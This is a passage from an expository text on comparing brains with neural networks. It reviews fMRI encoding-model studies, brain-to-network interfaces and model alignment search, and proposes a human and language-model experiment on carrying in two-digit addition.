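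Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a language model to design the manipulation. They first recorded five people's brain responses with fMRI as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They then fitted an encoding model to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network from one layer of GPT2-XL. On sentences left out of the fitting, predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

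The team then calculated a predicted response for about 1.8 million other sentences. They picked 250 that should produce very strong responses ("drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will.") and 250 that should produce very weak ones ("suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch."). New participants read these along with ordinary sentences from the original set:

| Order of the sentences | New participants | Response to drive sentences | Response to suppress sentences |
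|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed | 3 | 85.7% above ordinary ones | 97.5% below ordinary ones |
| Grouped by kind | 4 | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |

Responses changed in the predicted direction in both designs, which is impressive because both the people and the sentences were new. The size of the effect is less certain, since it depended heavily on the design and only seven people took part. In another test with two participants, the team altered random sentences step by step instead of searching for existing ones. Changes meant to raise responses raised them by 57%, but changes meant to lower them failed, probably because many of the altered sentences had become little more than lists of words, which the encoding model had not learned to handle.

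The correlation for individual sentences in the mixed design was 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model could reach only 0.62, because of noise and differences between participants. For ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 and the estimated maximum was 0.39.

The experiment is causal in the sense that choosing a different sentence changed people's brain activity. It doesn't follow that GPT2-XL processes sentences as people do, since a model can predict a response without producing it by the same steps. For example, of the eight sums we timed earlier, the rounding pupil took longest over the five-digit sum without a carry, and the two-digit sum with a carry was among his fastest. The column pupil needs 5 seconds for the first and 2.5 for the second. A teacher could therefore double the column pupil's time by using the rounding pupil's times to choose between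 these sums, even though the two pupils use different methods.

Length affects both pupils this way, and some features of sentences may play a similar role. The language network responded more strongly to surprising sentences, and most strongly to those that were moderately grammatical and plausible. It responded less to sentences that are easy to picture. Any model whose states contain such information could help researchers find sentences that raise or lower the network's response. Tuckute and colleagues' predictions for the original sentences remained good when they replaced GPT2-XL with BERT-large, which reads the whole sentence at once instead of from left to right. They claim only that models and people have similar representations.

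The same search could provide better evidence about algorithms if its goal were to find, among millions of sentences, those for which two explicit theories of comprehension predict opposite responses. These sentences would separate the theories just as sums of the same length with and without a carry separate our two pupils. A strong response would then count against one of the theories, whichever model helped to find the sentence.

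### Putting brain activity into a network

Another approach is to take a state from a brain and let an artificial network finish the task. Sexton and Love (2022) did this in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* with VGG-16, a network that names the objects in photographs. They learned a linear map from activity in one brain region to the states of one layer, using pictures for which they had both. For a new picture, they replaced the layer's states with a person's translated brain activity and ran the remaining layers, without giving the network the image. If the person had been looking at a car, the network should answer "car".

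Earlier correlational studies had matched early visual areas with early network layers, and later areas with later layers. Sexton and Love found that every region worked best in the late layers, even the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. They found this in two sets of human fMRI data and, with a slightly different measure, in recordings from macaques. They attribute it to later areas sending information about the object back to earlier ones. The timing of the macaque recordings supported this. Overall activity in an earlier area first predicted activity in a later one, but the order was reversed for the information that could drive the network.

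This is a stricter test than a brain score because the translated activity has to lead the network to the right answer. But the researchers intervene only in the network, so they learn what it can do with information from the brain, not whether the brain uses that information. The pupil who adds by rounding but writes a 1 in the margin out of habit is a similar case. If we copied his 1 into the column pupil's sum, she would get the right answer, even though he never uses it.

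The network also contributes its own knowledge to the result. Standard classifiers that Sexton and Love trained on the brain data without VGG-16 performed at chance. Joining two systems successfully may also require less similarity between them than one would expect. Grant (2025) notes in *Model Alignment Search* that researchers have successfully joined parts of artificial networks that had learned notably different tasks.

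Grant proposes a more demanding comparison in which information has to pass between networks in both directions. The method learns a rotation for each network that puts the information they share into matching coordinates. It then swaps the shared part of the state within each network and between them, and checks whether the receiving network behaves as predicted.

The two networks that added a + b + c can illustrate a swap between networks. The first held S, the sum of the first two numbers, in a unit of its own, while the second mixed S with c. On the input (6, 1, 5), rotating the second network's states back gives S = 7. If we put this 7 into the first network while it processes (2, 3, 4), it should add c = 4 and output 11. A swap in the other direction should work too. If every such swap succeeds, both networks use S, even though no single unit in the second holds it.

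Grant tried the method on small networks that did number tasks, such as producing as many symbols as they had just received. Recurrent networks could encode numbers differently depending on the task, so even networks of the same kind do not always represent a number the same way.

When researchers compare a model with a brain, half of these swaps are impossible, because nobody can write a network's state into a person. Grant therefore offers a variant with an additional training objective based on "counterfactual latents", the states one would expect if a swap had worked. In our example, researchers could translate a model's "carry" state into a pattern of brain activity and compare it with a recording of someone solving another sum with a carry. Grant suggests that this variant may help in comparisons with brains, though the study tested only artificial networks. For the human half, the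 evidence would still be a resemblance between patterns, since researchers would not see a person's answer change.

### A proposed experiment on two-digit addition

The experiment proposed below tests, in both people and a language model, the claim that the solver works out whether the units add up to ten or more and uses the result to get the tens digit. It combines the mistakes people make under load with swaps in the model.

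Let the two numbers have tens a and c and units b and d. With an explicit carry k, the algorithm is

k = 1 if b + d is at least 10, and otherwise 0

answer = 10(a + c + k) + (b + d − 10k).

There are at least two rivals without this step. A solver may round and then correct, like one of our pupils, or combine an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. For 27 + 48 and 21 + 48, the three methods should lead to different mistakes:

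| Method | Intermediate results for 27 + 48 = 75 | Likely mistakes on 27 + 48 | Likely mistakes on 21 + 48 = 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | Units total 15, carry 1 | 65 | Few mistakes of ten |
| Rounding | 77, correction 2 | 77 | 71 or 79 |
| Estimate and last digit | About 75, last digit 5 | 65 or 85 | 59 or 79 |

A person who adds 21 + 48 by rounding 48 to 50 will answer 71 if they forget to subtract the extra 2. They will answer 79 if they subtract the 2 from 71 but forget to reduce the tens digit.

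An answer of 65 is not enough to show that someone lost a carry, because a bad estimate can produce it too. The direction of the mistakes helps distinguish the two. Someone who loses carries should be ten too low on sums with a carry and rarely ten out on other sums. If estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, someone who estimates should make mistakes of ten in both directions, whether or not the sum has a carry.

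Estimates could also be biased, for instance if people consider only the tens. Someone who knows only that the tens are 2 and 4 might always guess 69, the middle of the possible range. Choosing the number nearest to 69 with the right last digit gives the correct answer for 27 + 44, which is 71, but gives 67 instead of 77 for 28 + 49. People who add this way should therefore make many more mistakes when the units add up to 17 than when they add up to 11. The difference should be smaller for people who carry, because they have to remember a 1 in both cases.

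Sums of three numbers provide a further test. In 19 + 28 + 34 = 81, the carry is 2, so losing it gives 61. An estimate would have to be more than 15 too low to produce 61, so if people are estimating, smaller mistakes such as 71 should be more common.

### What people would do

Participants would see each sum on one line and could work it out in any order, so that researchers could see which method they chose. They would solve sums alone, while repeating a word, and while alternating between letters and days as in the experiments by Furst and Hitch. The sums would stay in view so that participants did not have to remember the numbers. Researchers would also measure the second task by itself, because people may keep up their arithmetic by neglecting the recitation.

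For sums with a carry, alternating should increase answers that are ten too low. This increase should be larger than the one caused by repeating a word, and larger than the increase alternating causes in other mistakes. The sums should be chosen so that a forgotten carry can be distinguished from other errors. In 28 + 57 = 85, for example, a person who answers 75 may have forgotten the carry or copied the 7 from 57. Furst and Hitch left out the digit 9 for a similar reason.

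We would instruct two further groups, one to add in columns and the other to round. These groups are positive controls, because we know roughly which method they are using. If the second task doesn't produce forgotten carries in the column group and forgotten corrections in the rounding group, we can't use it to infer which method other people use.

Two-digit sums are easier than those in the original experiments, so mistakes may be rare. Suppose 60 people each solve 50 sums with a carry during the alternating task, giving 3,000 answers. If they forget the carry in 3% of them, they will make 90 such mistakes, compared with 15 if the rate is 0.5% while they repeat a word. That is enough to compare the two conditions, but an average of 1.5 mistakes per person is too few to identify each person's method. A group in which some people carry and others round could therefore look like one in which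 everyone does a little of both. Response times and participants' reports could help separate these two possibilities.

### What researchers would do to the model

The model would have to be an open-weight one that can answer without writing out any steps. Researchers would take a base sum without a carry, such as 23 + 52 = 75, and a source sum with one, such as 16 + 35 = 51. They would replace part of the model's internal state on the base sum with the corresponding part from the source. The answer would then depend on what the model uses from that part:

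| Information the model takes from the swapped state | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 |
| The carry (1) | 85 |
| The total of the units (11) | 81 |
| The last digit (1) | 71 |
| The total of the tens without a carry (4) | 45 |
| The estimated size (about 51) | 55 |
| The total after rounding up (56) | 48 |
| The complete answer (51) | 51 |

Only the carry should raise the answer by ten and leave the last digit unchanged. The reverse swap, which replaces the carry state for 27 + 48 with the state from a sum that has no carry, matches the human experiment more closely. The answer should then become 65, the same answer a person gets by forgetting the carry.

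The model may spread the carry over many neurons, so researchers would need a method such as distributed alignment search. They should learn the direction that represents the carry from some sums and test it on others. Holding out all sums whose units digits add up to 9, 10 or 18 would work well, because a carry state has to treat 10 and 18 alike and 9 differently, whereas a state that only tracks the size of the units total should put 9 next to 10.

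Several controls would guard against false positives. Swapping the state between two sums that both have a carry should leave the answer unchanged. The same search for a carry direction should fail in an untrained copy of the model, and the swapped states should resemble states the model has on real sums. Ablating the carry direction should make the model less accurate on sums with a carry. If it doesn't, the model may not normally use that direction.

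Comparison models are just as important. Shah and colleagues argue that a match in a single model shows at most that a match is possible, and that comparisons are needed to learn which features produce it. Researchers could train one small network to use a carry and another to combine an estimate with a last digit, then run the whole procedure on both. If the procedure works, they should find a carry only in the first network. They should also test a language model from another family, in case the result depends on one company's training data.

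The two halves still differ in that a swap replaces the carry with a definite value, while a second task presumably only makes it less reliable. Researchers could therefore also weaken the model's carry state gradually, by moving it towards its average over all sums, and record which mistakes appear first. If the model mostly omits carries and rarely adds unnecessary ones, its mistakes would resemble the students'. If it does both equally often, the model and people may both have a carry but lose it in different ways.

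### How to read the two results together

| People under load | Model after the swaps | What the results favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly forgotten carries | The carry swap changes the answer by ten | Both use a carry |
| Mostly forgotten carries | Only the estimate and last-digit swaps work | People carry, but the model does not |
| Mostly forgotten corrections | The carry swap changes the answer by ten | The model carries, but people round |
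| Mistakes of ten in both directions, with or without a carry | Only the estimate and last-digit swaps work | Both combine an estimate with a last digit |
| No selective increase in any mistake | Any result | No conclusion about people |
| Any result | The test fails in the network trained to carry | No conclusion about the model |

The top row requires both that people carry and that the model does, so we can't be more confident in it than in the less certain of those two conclusions. If the results made us 90% confident in each, independently, we would be only 81% confident in both.

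Even a clear result in the top row would be consistent with several methods. Many people add 27 and 48 by adding 20 and 40 to get 60, then 7 and 8 to get 15, then 60 and 15 to get 75. If they forget the ten in 15, they also answer 65. This method and column addition both move a ten from the units to the tens, so they share an algorithm at that level, but they take the steps in a different order. The experiment could not show which order people or the model use, or whether either retrieves the sum of 7 and 8 from memory or calculates it.

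It would not show that people and the model store the carry in the same way either. The swap changes what the model's state represents, but the second task might leave a person's memory of the carry intact and disrupt the control needed to use it. Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing second tasks that mainly require memory with ones that mainly require switching. They could also include sums with a carry of 2. If people store the amount, some should remember that there was a carry but get its size wrong, and answer 71 instead of 81 to 19 + 28 + 34. A bad estimate can also produce 71, so this error would be informative only if the other tests had already ruled out estimation.

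Finally, addition is an unusually favourable case. Schools teach column addition explicitly, and language models learn from many texts that explain it, so people and models could have learned to carry from the same instructions. There is no comparable textbook procedure for understanding a sentence or deciding how much risk to take. For those tasks, researchers would first need theories precise enough to predict a particular wrong answer.
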